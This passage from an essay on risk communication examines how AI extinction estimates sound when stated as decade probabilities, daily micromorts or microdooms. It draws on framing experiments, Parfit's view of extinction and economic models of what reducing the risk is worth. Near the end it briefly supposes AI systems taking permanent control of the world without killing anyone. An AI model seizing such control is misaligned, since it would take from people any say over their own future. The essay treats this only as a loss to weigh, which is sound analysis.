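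The second experiment, with 64 students, was about radiation from mobile phones, and the gap was even wider, at 68 against 26. Students who read "every year" were more interested in the problem if the article recommended easy precautions, such as a hands-free device, than harder ones, such as keeping calls short. Those who read "every day" were equally interested either way.

The third experiment showed that daily wording can also reassure. When 153 students read about heart disease, "every day" made their own risk seem higher if the message was about people who succumb to it (56 against 42), but lower if it was about people who avoid it (34 against 42). By the same reasoning, a 99.997 per cent chance of surviving each day might sound safer than a 90 per cent chance of surviving the decade, though both express Hubinger's estimate.

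To isolate the effect of the time words, Chandran and Menon left out the number of people affected. Real statistics include that number, which gets smaller as the period gets shorter. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, therefore tested which effect was stronger. They asked 48 Australian students to rate eleven causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25, once with deaths per day and once, about a week later, with the equivalent number per year.

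People gave every cause of death a higher rating when deaths were stated per year than when they were stated per day. The average rating was 14.5 with yearly deaths and 13.2 with daily ones. Road accidents showed the largest difference, scoring 16.4 as 2,200 deaths a year and 13.1 as six a day. Printing the number or the time span in bold at the start of the sentence did not change this result.

Bonner and Newell attribute this to the ratio bias, the tendency to focus on how many people die and pay too little attention to how many were at risk or over how long. In an earlier experiment they cite, people thought cancer was riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. They suggest that Chandran and Menon's students were given no number, and may have used the time span to guess what "a significant number" meant.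 When people were given actual numbers, this effect was too weak to matter for most of them.

This is a plausible way to reconcile the two results, but it rests on one small study with a difference of 1.3 points. Eighteen of the 48 students rated the daily numbers higher. Bonner and Newell think these students might be less comfortable with numbers and so pay more attention to the words. If that is right, a daily figure for AI risk could alarm some readers and reassure others.

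Making a danger feel nearer doesn't always make people more worried about it. In *The impact of temporal framing of breast cancer risk on perceptions*, Stoffel, Natale and von Wagner (2025) gave 1,052 women in their forties one of two true statements. Half read that 1 in 69 women get a diagnosis of breast cancer between 40 and 50, and the others read that 1 in 29 get one between 60 and 70. The first group felt the danger was closer in time, but they didn't consider it more serious or show more interest in checking themselves. The nearer risk was less than half the size of the later one, which may have cancelled out the effect of its nearness.

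### What the experiments predict for AI

None of these experiments concerned AI or human extinction, so any prediction involves some guesswork. The table applies their results to different wordings of Hubinger's estimate.

| Wording | Likely reaction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "10 per cent in the next ten years" | Seems larger than the yearly or daily equivalent | Keller and colleagues, Chaudhry and colleagues |
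| "1 per cent a year" | Seems smaller, but many people would still want protection | Chaudhry and colleagues |
| "29 in a million a day" | May seem too small to worry about | Slovic and colleagues, Henrich and colleagues |
| "100,000 micromorts in ten years" | Seems larger than "29 micromorts a day" | Bonner and Newell |
| "Every day, AI puts your life at risk" | Feels close and personal | Chandran and Menon |

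The word "micromort" makes these predictions harder because it doesn't spell out the "one in a million". A reader who doesn't know the term sees only the number 29, which is larger than 10. If people pay too much attention to the first number they see, "29 micromorts a day" could sound worse than "10 per cent in ten years". Whether it does would depend on how well they understand the unit.

Most of these studies also measured how worried people were, not whether they understood the risk. A format that raises concern is useful for selling flood insurance, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Bonner and Newell give the example of a vaccine whose side effects sound so alarming that people avoid it and run a larger risk from the disease.

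A fairer test of a format would be whether people can use it. An experimenter could give different groups the decade figure, the daily figure, or the daily figure with a driving comparison, and then ask everyone for the chance of dying within ten years. Someone who understood "29 in a million a day" should answer about 10 per cent. The experimenter could also ask which of several other risks are larger than this one, and micromorts should make that comparison easy.

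### Comparisons with other risks

The 1988 manual for chemical plants ranked risk comparisons by how acceptable people would find them, with comparisons between unrelated risks at the bottom. In 1990, Roth and colleagues tested the ranking by asking four groups of people how acceptable they found fourteen of the manual's example statements. The answers did not correlate with the ranking.

Comparing AI with driving may therefore annoy people less than the manual suggests. But the experiment doesn't settle this, because people may react differently when judging a list of statements than when hearing one from the manager of a nearby factory. It also measured whether people found a comparison acceptable, and they might accept one that misleads them.

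Using driving as the comparison could also affect how worried people feel. Sandman, the risk consultant who helped write the manual, says that people correctly place car crashes near the top when asked to rank the dangers in their lives. They still drive carelessly, because driving is familiar and feels under their control. Flying frightens them more, even though it is safer. A comparison with driving may therefore help people understand the size of the AI risk while also making it seem like a normal part of life. The comparison with a dangerous new Boeing aircraft would probably frighten them more, even if the probability were the same.

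In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026), who writes about the psychology of investing, compares AI to an imagined new form of cheap nuclear power with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He expects most people would want to hold off. The comparison changes the technology but keeps the event and the probability close to those in the AI debate. Readers can therefore use it to check whether they are being consistent, though it doesn't help them judge how large 10 per cent is.

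### Have the units themselves been tested?

The best evidence comes from trials of effective age, a measure related to the microlife. For example, a 50-year-old smoker whose lungs work like those of a healthy 60-year-old has a "lung age" of 60. Doctors can also calculate a "heart age" from blood pressure, cholesterol and similar measurements. Spiegelhalter reviewed the trials in his 2016 article on effective age.

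Telling people their lung age or heart age has had mixed results. In one trial, 14 per cent of smokers who learned their lung age quit, compared with 6 per cent of those who didn't. In another, researchers randomly assigned more than 3,000 people to receive ordinary medical advice, a conventional risk score or their heart age. After a year, health measurements had improved in both groups given a number, and had improved more in the heart-age group. But a study of 144 smokers cast doubt on whether lung age motivates people to quit, and other researchers have suggested that smokers with a normal lung age may feel less need to quit.

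None of these trials tested micromorts or microlives. Four years after introducing the microlife, Spiegelhalter called for randomised trials comparing effective age with other ways of describing long-term risks, including the time lost per cigarette, which is the idea behind the microlife.

Even a successful trial of lung age would provide little evidence about how people react to estimates of AI risk. Smokers who hear their lung age learn something about their own bodies and can act on it that day, whereas no change in their habits will lower the risk from AI.

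### Why people shrug off extinction

Sandman thinks people judge a risk mainly by how upset they are about it, which he calls outrage. Extinction ought to upset people more than car crashes do, because it would be catastrophic, unfamiliar and memorable. In his 2016 email tracing the history of the 0.1 per cent figure, he gives five reasons why it often doesn't, based on his consulting experience and on research on other dangers.

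Some people are too frightened of a risk to think about it. Sandman calls this denial, and believes that many people underestimated the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War because they found the prospect unbearable. Telling people in denial how serious the risk is only makes them avoid the subject more. A small daily number might be easier for them to face than 10 per cent, but a comparison meant to make the danger feel real could make their denial worse.

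Others feel that nothing can be done, or at least nothing they could do themselves. Any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, but few people could make such a list for an AI takeover, and a figure in micromorts doesn't provide one. People in the flood experiments could buy complete protection for a small sum, so those results may not apply to a risk that nobody can insure against.

The third reason is that people don't feel responsible for preventing extinction. A driver is responsible for not crashing, whereas preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war seems like somebody else's job. People can learn from a per-person risk what could happen to them, but not whose job it is to prevent it.

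Some people find extinction too unlikely to consider. According to Sandman, people tend to exaggerate unlikely disasters but round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible". This is the one reason that a number might address directly, since someone who assumes the risk is practically zero may be surprised to learn that it exceeds their risk from driving. The decade figure would probably do this better than the daily figure of 29 in a million, which is much easier to round down to nothing. Sandman also expects many people to explain away even an indisputable calculation by reasoning that anything so much worse than past disasters must be very improbable.

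Surveys suggest that many people think AI extinction is possible. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reports that 912 college graduates put its chance by 2100 at 2 per cent, close to the 3 per cent that AI specialists gave. This agreement is unusual, because the public normally fears technologies such as nuclear power much more than experts do. A 2 per cent chance by 2100 is about 0.7 micromorts a day, more than twice the risk of driving 10,000 miles a year in the United States. But the public's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, so the 2 per cent may not reflect a settled belief.

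Sandman's last reason is that people may dislike the precautions more than the danger. When he campaigned in the 1980s to freeze the production of nuclear weapons, he found that some Americans feared Soviet domination more than nuclear war. In 2016 he said that AI's promised benefits make people reluctant to consider a takeover. A personal risk figure doesn't address this objection, because it leaves out what people would have to give up to avoid the danger.

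Wiggins offers a similar explanation for the muted reaction to Hubinger's estimate. Nuclear power makes people think of bombs and meltdowns, while most people see AI as a helpful tool and its dangers as abstract. He thinks "bland probabilities" will change few minds, but a serious AI accident, such as a long power cut, might change many. In the third of Keller and colleagues' flood studies, photographs of flooded houses made people think the risk was greater, which gives his view some support.

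Forecasters on the website Metaculus also became more worried after seeing what AI could do. Mandel found that in the nine months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their estimated date for an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, moved from 2050 to 2038. They may have been reacting to new evidence about how fast AI was advancing as well as to a more vivid impression of it.

Sandman goes further than Wiggins and writes that teaching people the statistics "will do shockingly little good". He thinks Americans eventually started wearing seat belts because of traffic fines, habit, and children taught at school to nag their parents. Slovic and colleagues had suspected in 1978 that a strictly enforced seat belt law might be necessary, despite their results with the lifetime figure.

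But he also believes people torn between "it's awful" and "it's unlikely" tend to argue for whichever side they aren't hearing. To alarm them, he advises stressing how unlikely the disaster is, so that they remind themselves how terrible it would be. If he is right, a risk of 29 in a million a day could worry them more than a description of the world ending. People with no opinion of their own would probably accept that the disaster is unlikely, and people with a firm opinion would stick to it.

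## What does a personal figure leave out when everyone would die together?

A risk in micromorts is one person's chance of death, and it is the same whether that person would die alone or with everyone else. This hardly matters for driving, because most fatal crashes kill one or two people. In an extinction, everyone else would die too and nobody would be born afterwards, and the personal figure leaves out both losses.

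### Eight thousand deaths or none

Suppose each of the world's eight billion people takes a separate one-in-a-million risk of dying today. On average, 8,000 of them would die. Because the risks are independent, the standard deviation is only about 89, so the number of deaths would almost certainly fall between 7,700 and 8,300.

If there is a one-in-a-million chance that something kills everyone today, each person again faces one micromort, and the expected number of deaths is again 8,000. But the actual number of deaths would be either zero or about 8 billion.

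| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 micromort | 1 micromort |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely outcome | about 8,000 deaths | no deaths |
| Chance that a family of four loses at least one member | 4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the whole family dies | 1 in 10^24 | 1 in a million |
| Chance that everyone on Earth dies | practically zero | 1 in a million |

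The two cases differ even for someone who cares only about their own family. Separate risks are more likely to leave that person bereaved, while the shared risk is far more likely to kill the whole family.

If Hubinger's estimate of at least 29 micromorts a day described a separate risk to each person, AI would kill about 230,000 people every day. That is more than the 170,000 who now die daily from all causes, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Officials could detect the danger by counting deaths, without a forecast. If everyone would die together, the same 29 micromorts a day mean a 90 per cent chance that the decade passes with no deaths from AI.

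A tiny personal risk can also hide a large expected loss. The physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) discusses other physicists' upper limit on the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. The limit was 2 in 100 million, or 0.02 micromorts per person, which is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Most people would ignore a risk that small. But with six billion people alive at the time, the limit meant 120 expected deaths, and few laboratories would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people.

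Kent argues that expected deaths, if anything, understate the seriousness of such a risk. Investors demand a higher average return for a bigger gamble, and he thinks a society should be at least as cautious with lives, so that N deaths together count for at least N times as much as one. On this view, a risk of global catastrophe is negligible only if expected deaths are well below one. For a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, that means a probability well below 1 in 8 billion. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100, the lowest of the group estimates converted earlier, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

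### Two hazards with fifty deaths a year

In a 1987 article for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Sandman asked readers to compare two hazards. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year, scattered across the country. Hazard B has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people sometime in the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, because a one-in-ten chance of 5,000 deaths amounts to 500 expected deaths over ten years. Sandman expected the public to accept A but certainly not B.

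Expected deaths can't explain the difference in reaction, but micromorts explain part of it. Hazard A, spread over roughly 240 million Americans, came to about 0.2 micromorts per person per year. Residents of the neighbourhood in Hazard B have a 10 per cent chance of dying within ten years, which is 29 micromorts a day. By coincidence, this is also Hubinger's minimum for the whole world. Hazard B is unfair as well as catastrophic, because only those 5,000 people face the risk.

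A cleaner comparison would keep the danger in one neighbourhood and change only the timing. Suppose Hazard C kills about 50 of the same 5,000 residents each year, one at a time. Their personal risk is nearly the same as under B, but the neighbourhood survives, and residents can see what is happening and move away after the first few deaths. If people still found B worse than C, unfairness couldn't be the reason.

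### Ninety-nine per cent or everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the destruction of humanity would be much worse than most people suppose. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

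The two wars are almost identical in micromorts. For someone who doesn't know whether they would survive, the first war carries 990,000 micromorts and the second carries a million.

Parfit's reason is that only the second war would destroy humanity's long future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If its whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up less than a second. He thought two different groups could agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness of all the people who would never live. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness but a lot about science, art and progress towards a just world, would expect the greatest achievements to lie ahead.

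The argument works only if the survivors of the first war recover and the long future is worth having, neither of which affects the number of micromorts. Some people dispute the second condition because they deny that failing to create happy people is a loss at all.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether Parfit was right about what most people think. They removed the nuclear war from his example and lowered the 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Anyone who only counts deaths would choose the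 first, since it amounts to 6.4 billion deaths and the second to 1.6 billion.

| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% | 39% |
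| Survivors recover and go on to a long, wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Most people therefore saw the deaths as the main loss, as Parfit had predicted. Schubert and colleagues think sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the future. This would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when people became sterile and nobody was killed, although the American result for sterility could have been due to chance. Reminding people about the future also had a large effect, which suggests that many hadn't thought about it.

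The last row needs more caution. Respondents were told that humanity recovers and that war, crime and sadness disappear, so their answers don't show what they would conclude from their own beliefs about the future. Of 28 people who work or campaign to prevent extinction and who answered the plain version, without such prompting, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad. A figure in micromorts is closer to the ordinary reader's view than to theirs.

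People might care more if the number of victims were easier to see. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. For a resident of that city, the same probability means the same personal risk in both cases, and only the number of other victims differs.

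When people answered the question about the city first, their median threshold for extinction fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But answering it first made no detectable difference to how people chose between reducing extinction risks and spending on things such as healthcare or education. Stating the number of lives beside a personal figure may therefore help readers grasp the scale without changing what they want governments to do.

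In another of the surveys, Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare and poverty but ahead of car crashes, which came last. A writer who compares AI with driving is therefore comparing it with a danger that people consider a low priority for society. Coleman and colleagues also asked why extinction would be bad. People most strongly endorsed three reasons, none of which a micromort measures: the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

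### Are the people alive now reason enough?

The unit leaves out the future, but this may not matter if the deaths of present people already justify acting. Lewis (2018) argues in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that even if only existing people count, fairly small reductions in the probability of extinction could be very good value, because extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths (the population at the time). William MacAskill, a philosopher best known for arguing that future generations matter, wrote in a reply to Scott Alexander's essay *Long-termism vs existential risk* that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes "even if everyone only cared about the next 20 years".

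A personal unit suits this argument because readers don't need a theory about unborn people to understand that something might kill them and their children. A risk of several per cent is large enough to deserve attention for that reason alone.

MacAskill was nevertheless nervous about relying on the agreement between people who care about the present and people who care about the distant future. He called it fragile because it could break down as more money goes into the field or the evidence changes. The two groups might disagree about building a shelter, for example. Suppose it would keep 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe that killed everyone else, and that they could rebuild. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 10 per cent, the shelter would reduce the average person's risk only from 100,000 micromorts to 99,999.9, but for Parfit it might be among the most valuable buildings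 in the world.

Counting only present people can even favour taking the risk. Bostrom (the philosopher whose figure for daily deaths appears above) deliberately leaves future generations out of his 2026 paper. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, it cures ageing and they have 1,400. Launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, so it raises life expectancy if

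(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and therefore x < 97 per cent.

At a 10 per cent risk of extinction, or 100,000 micromorts, the average person would have an expected 1,260 years left, a gain of more than 21 million microlives. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the risk of extinction would have to be below 33 per cent for life expectancy to rise.

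Bostrom's more cautious models allow for people's dislike of gambling with their lives and for safety research that makes waiting worthwhile, and many of them favour a short pause before launch. But his simple model shows the problem with a purely personal measure. Its answer stays the same if, instead of a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, 97 per cent of people die for certain and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second plan mass murder, and anyone who agrees with Parfit should think the first is even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

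### The microdoom

Some people who work on AI safety measure the collective risk in microdooms. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum essay, defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe and estimates how many one person's career could prevent. If the catastrophe is extinction, one microdoom exposes every person alive to one micromort. But if eight billion people each face a separate risk of one micromort, the chance that they all die is practically zero.

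The essay offers three simple models.

1. In the first, each new researcher helps less than the one before, so the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. A workforce of 100,000 would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. Starting from about 350 people, one more reduces it by roughly 0.2 / (350 × ln 100,000), which is 49 microdooms.
2. In the second, the benefit grows in a straight line. Going from 350 people to 10,000 reduces the risk by 10 points, so each extra person prevents about 10 microdooms.
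3. The third looks at people already in the field and assumes that a tenth of them do 90 per cent of the good. If all 350 together reduce the risk by 10 points, the median person prevents 31 microdooms and the average person 286.

These outputs contain little information beyond the assumptions. The average of 286, for instance, is 10 per cent divided by 350. If the field's total effect were a hundredth of a percentage point, the average would be 0.29. The essay calls its models "extremely naive" yet concludes that one more professional prevents at least one microdoom, which the models cannot establish.

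Microdooms make the scale of the stakes clear. Preventing one microdoom of extinction saves 8,000 present lives on average. At $5,000 per life, roughly what the most effective global-health charities spend, that would be worth $40 million. A calculation in the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* gives a similar figure. According to that calculation, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than those charities do if it cost less than $234 billion. One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms, so the limit is $23.4 million per microdoom.

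Gowers valued the 0.1 per cent reduction, which is 1,000 microdooms, at more than eight million lives. That figure counts only people alive today. For someone who shares Parfit's view, each microdoom also represents a millionth of everything humanity might become, and present lives are a tiny part of that total.

One reader of the microdoom essay objected to taking such expected values literally. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had warned against doing so even for health charities, which can check their results. Estimates for AI safety are much harder to check.

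Another reader pointed out that the number of microdooms depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose a safety measure reduces the risk of extinction this decade from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. If there is no danger afterwards, the measure prevents 10,000 microdooms. If humanity instead faces a 10 per cent risk in each of the next nine decades, a later catastrophe may undo the benefit. The chance of surviving the century then rises only from 34.9 to 35.3 per cent, so the measure prevents about 3,900 microdooms. In both cases it takes 10,000 micromorts off each person's risk for this decade. People can therefore agree on the reduction in micromorts even if they disagree about later risks, and so about the number of microdooms prevented.

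### Catastrophes that kill nobody

If AI systems took permanent control of the world but let everyone live out a normal life, the event would score zero micromorts and zero microlives. It could score better than zero if the systems improved medicine. It would still be an existential catastrophe, because people would have permanently lost any say over their future.

Mass sterility is another example, and one of the scenarios that Schubert and colleagues asked people about. A catastrophe that left everyone unable to have children would kill nobody directly and need not raise any living person's risk of death, but humanity would be extinct in little more than a century.

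Public debate often treats extinction and similarly bad outcomes as part of the same risk. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, titled after a phrase by the AI researcher Samuel Marks, Benthall (2026) asks which outcomes are similarly bad. He defines risk as a hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. When AI threatens to kill people, their lives are exposed. Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion to ask a chicken what it is like not to be the most intelligent species is a warning about domination, which Benthall calls "a different Exposure". He thinks judging this danger requires evidence from social science about how domination has succeeded or failed in the past.

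Howard's method for disabilities could put part of this loss on the same scale as death. Suppose someone rates a year under permanent AI rule as half as good as a year of freedom. They should then treat a small chance of living under it as half as bad as an equal chance of dying, so a one-in-a-million chance would count as half a micromort. But people would disagree widely about the rating, and it would cover only what the living lose.

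A microdoom includes the whole loss, whether or not anyone dies. Converting microdooms into micromorts requires an estimate of how many people would die, as does converting any p(doom) that includes takeovers.

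## Do the units show how much AI risk to accept or pay to remove?

Micromorts can help a government price a small cut in AI risk, such as a tenth of a percentage point, but not decide whether a 10 per cent chance of extinction is acceptable. For a risk that large, the price of a micromort depends on whether someone is accepting the risk or removing it, and on how fast extra money or extra years of life lose their value. Calculations of the largest risk worth taking give answers from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent.

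### Howard's price at 100,000 micromorts

At $2.43 each, 100,000 micromorts, or a 10 per cent chance of death, come to $243,000. But Howard trusted that price only up to about 1,000 micromorts. In his full model, the 25-year-old in his example would want about $23 million to accept a 10 per cent chance of immediate death, but would pay only about $143,000 to avoid one.

The first sum is so large because 10 per cent is just below 10.3 per cent, the largest risk he would accept for any payment. The payment would have to raise his spending from $20,000 to about $1.3 million a year. He would want only about $220,000 to accept a 5 per cent risk, so doubling the risk raises the price about a hundredfold. In Smith and Keeney's version of the model, no sum would be enough.

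The second sum is small because it has to come out of his $20,000 a year. Paying $143,000 means living on about $7,900 less a year for the rest of his life, and each further cut in spending hurts him more than the last.

Hubinger's estimate spreads the risk over ten years, which comes to about 10,500 micromorts a year, still ten times Howard's limit. Howard's method for continuing dangers gives these sums for the same man, in 1979 dollars:

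| | 10% risk today | 10% risk spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at $2.43 per micromort | $243,000 | $243,000 |
| Payment he would demand to accept it | about $23 million | about $0.9 million |
| Payment he would make to remove it | about $143,000 | about $137,000 |

He demands far less when the risk is spread over time, since he would probably have some years to enjoy the money even if the catastrophe came. The fixed price is still too high in some cases and too low in others.

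### What a small reduction is worth

Governments usually price safety with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, or $11.80 per micromort. Howard's $2.43 is close to that, at about $11 in today's money. Agencies base their figures on risks of around 1 in 10,000, or 100 micromorts, by asking people what they would pay for a reduction of that size or by looking at what people buy and which jobs they take.

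In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this price to argue that the US should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if it counts only the benefits to its present citizens. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the three dangers into a 17 per cent chance that a catastrophe will kill at least five billion people within a century. This gives the average American about a 1 per cent risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

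They then cost a package of precautions.

1. The package costs at most $400 billion over ten years, and reduces the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk falls by about 550 micromorts. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
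4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

The package therefore passes the test on cautious assumptions. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, and less cautious official figures, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

This calculation stays within Howard's range. Each American would pay about $1,200 to remove 550 micromorts, or $2.20 per micromort, which is below the lowest official price of about $3.60 after discounting. The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 percentage points, the package would cost present Americans more than it was worth to them on the cautious figures.

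Most of the money goes to biological defences, including a system for detecting new pathogens in waste water. Only a small share, up to $10 billion, goes to research on AI safety and governance. Taken alone, this research would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by about 16 in a million. A sceptic who puts the total risk from AI at 1 in 10,000 could accept the spending if the research removed about a sixth of that risk.

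### Jones's 15.8 per cent

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI risk alone, starting with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 micromorts. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of $85,000.

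Whether to spend that much depends on what the money can achieve. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction within ten years, half of which no amount of spending could remove. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. In his March 2025 draft, he concludes that the US should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million runs with different inputs, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs.

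The 15.8 per cent doesn't follow from those inputs. Giving up a year's consumption, about $56,000 per person, would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. The first dollars spent are the most effective, but each buys only about 60 cents' worth of safety, so the best policy in this example is to spend nothing.

The draft appears to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods, which overstates the value of a life tenfold. With consistent units, the formula gives 15.8 per cent of GDP at a risk of 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate could still use Jones's model to justify very large spending. But that spending would remove about 33,000 micromorts per person, and the $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks. Jones partly allows for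 this, because in his model each further cut in consumption reduces welfare by more than the last.

### Growth in return for risk

In an earlier paper (2024), Jones asked how much risk people should accept if AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. Jones's answer, as summarised in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is that the growth is worth the risk only if people have nearly logarithmic utility or expect to live much longer. With logarithmic utility, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they already are. If extra income loses its value faster than that, even unlimited income adds only a finite amount to their wellbeing.

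The values in Jones's 2025 paper show where the limit might lie. He treats a life with 40 years left as worth 180 years of average consumption, so each remaining year is worth 4.5. With his assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, unlimited wealth would raise this to only 5.5. A risk x is worth taking if

(1 − x) × 5.5 > 4.5, and therefore x < 18 per cent.

If people lived twice as long on their present incomes, the highest acceptable risk by the same calculation would be 50 per cent. This is why longer lives change Jones's answer so much.

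Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the 2024 model to include growth without advanced AI and the option of pausing to work on safety. Both additions are realistic, and the first weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people who will become richer anyway gain less from AI.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much more cautious. They imagine a benevolent planner who expects AI to raise growth to 30 per cent a year and discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. If the danger comes all at once when AI takes over, the planner should go ahead with AI only when the chance of extinction is below 0.28 per cent, or 2,800 micromorts. In effect, the planner values the extra growth at only 0.28 per cent of the value of survival without it. The same planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a risk of around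 1 per cent entirely. Jones, by contrast, assumes that half the risk would remain however much people spent.

### Limits written for factories

Regulators often avoid these calculations by setting a maximum risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, uses about 100 micromorts a year as the upper limit for a member of the public. A 10 per cent risk over a decade is about 10,500 micromorts a year, or about 105 times the limit.

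With lower estimates, whether AI risk falls within the limit depends on which forecast the regulator accepts. The superforecasters' median from 2022 comes to about 49 micromorts a year, which is within the limit. The estimates from the tournament's specialists, at about 390, and from the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, at about 510, are above it.

The limit was also meant for local hazards. If a chemical plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to 100 micromorts a year each, it will kill one of them every ten years on average. The same limit applied to eight billion people would permit 800,000 expected deaths a year, and the deaths could all come at once. A limit for AI that accounted for the number of people exposed would have to be much lower than 100 micromorts a year.

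An inspector can also visit a chemical plant, look up how often its valves fail and order the owner to fix them. People who still dislike the risk can move away. An AI developer has no comparable failure records for superintelligence, and nobody can move away from the risk. The possible benefits of AI are far greater than those of a chemical plant, so supporters could argue for a looser limit. But that would require weighing benefits against deaths, which a fixed limit is supposed to make unnecessary.

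### A risk nobody can decline

Howard thought that people should have to consent to risks others impose on them. The man in his example values a 10 per cent risk of death at no less than $243,000, far above the threshold of about $10 at which a court could stop an activity. One objector anywhere in the world could therefore halt a project that imposed this risk.

Howard's way round such objectors, buying options in several places, doesn't work for extinction, because everyone on Earth lives in the affected area.

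His other safeguards also fail. For risks above about 1 in 1,000, he wanted people to be able to change their minds after selling their consent, but nobody could withdraw once a superintelligence was out of control. Insurance would be useless too, because no insurer would survive an extinction to compensate the victims' families, who would also be dead.

Someone at the 1979 symposium objected that all of society imposes serious risks on other people. In the discussion, which Howard and Matheson reprint, Howard agreed that many people do, but said he would not do it intentionally or encourage it. Applied strictly, his principle rules out building any AI that carries a serious risk of extinction, however large the benefits.

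In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks requiring everyone's consent goes too far, because it would amount to a complete ban. He asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. A global vote would at least be a way to ask the people at risk, which no AI company has done. But Howard wouldn't have counted a vote as consent, because the majority would be imposing the risk on everyone who voted against it. He told the symposium that he was no more responsible for the government he voted for than a slave is for slavery.

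Refusing consent also leads to deaths if AI would have cured people who are now dying. Howard's principle treats these people differently from those AI would endanger, because it forbids endangering others but doesn't require rescuing anyone. A person who cares only about the number of deaths has no reason to make that distinction.

### AI as risky surgery

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a healthy player could put the gun down and live. If superintelligence could cure ageing, people alive today might gain centuries.

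If the analogy is right, AI belongs with the risky medical decisions for which Howard thought a price per micromort unsuitable.

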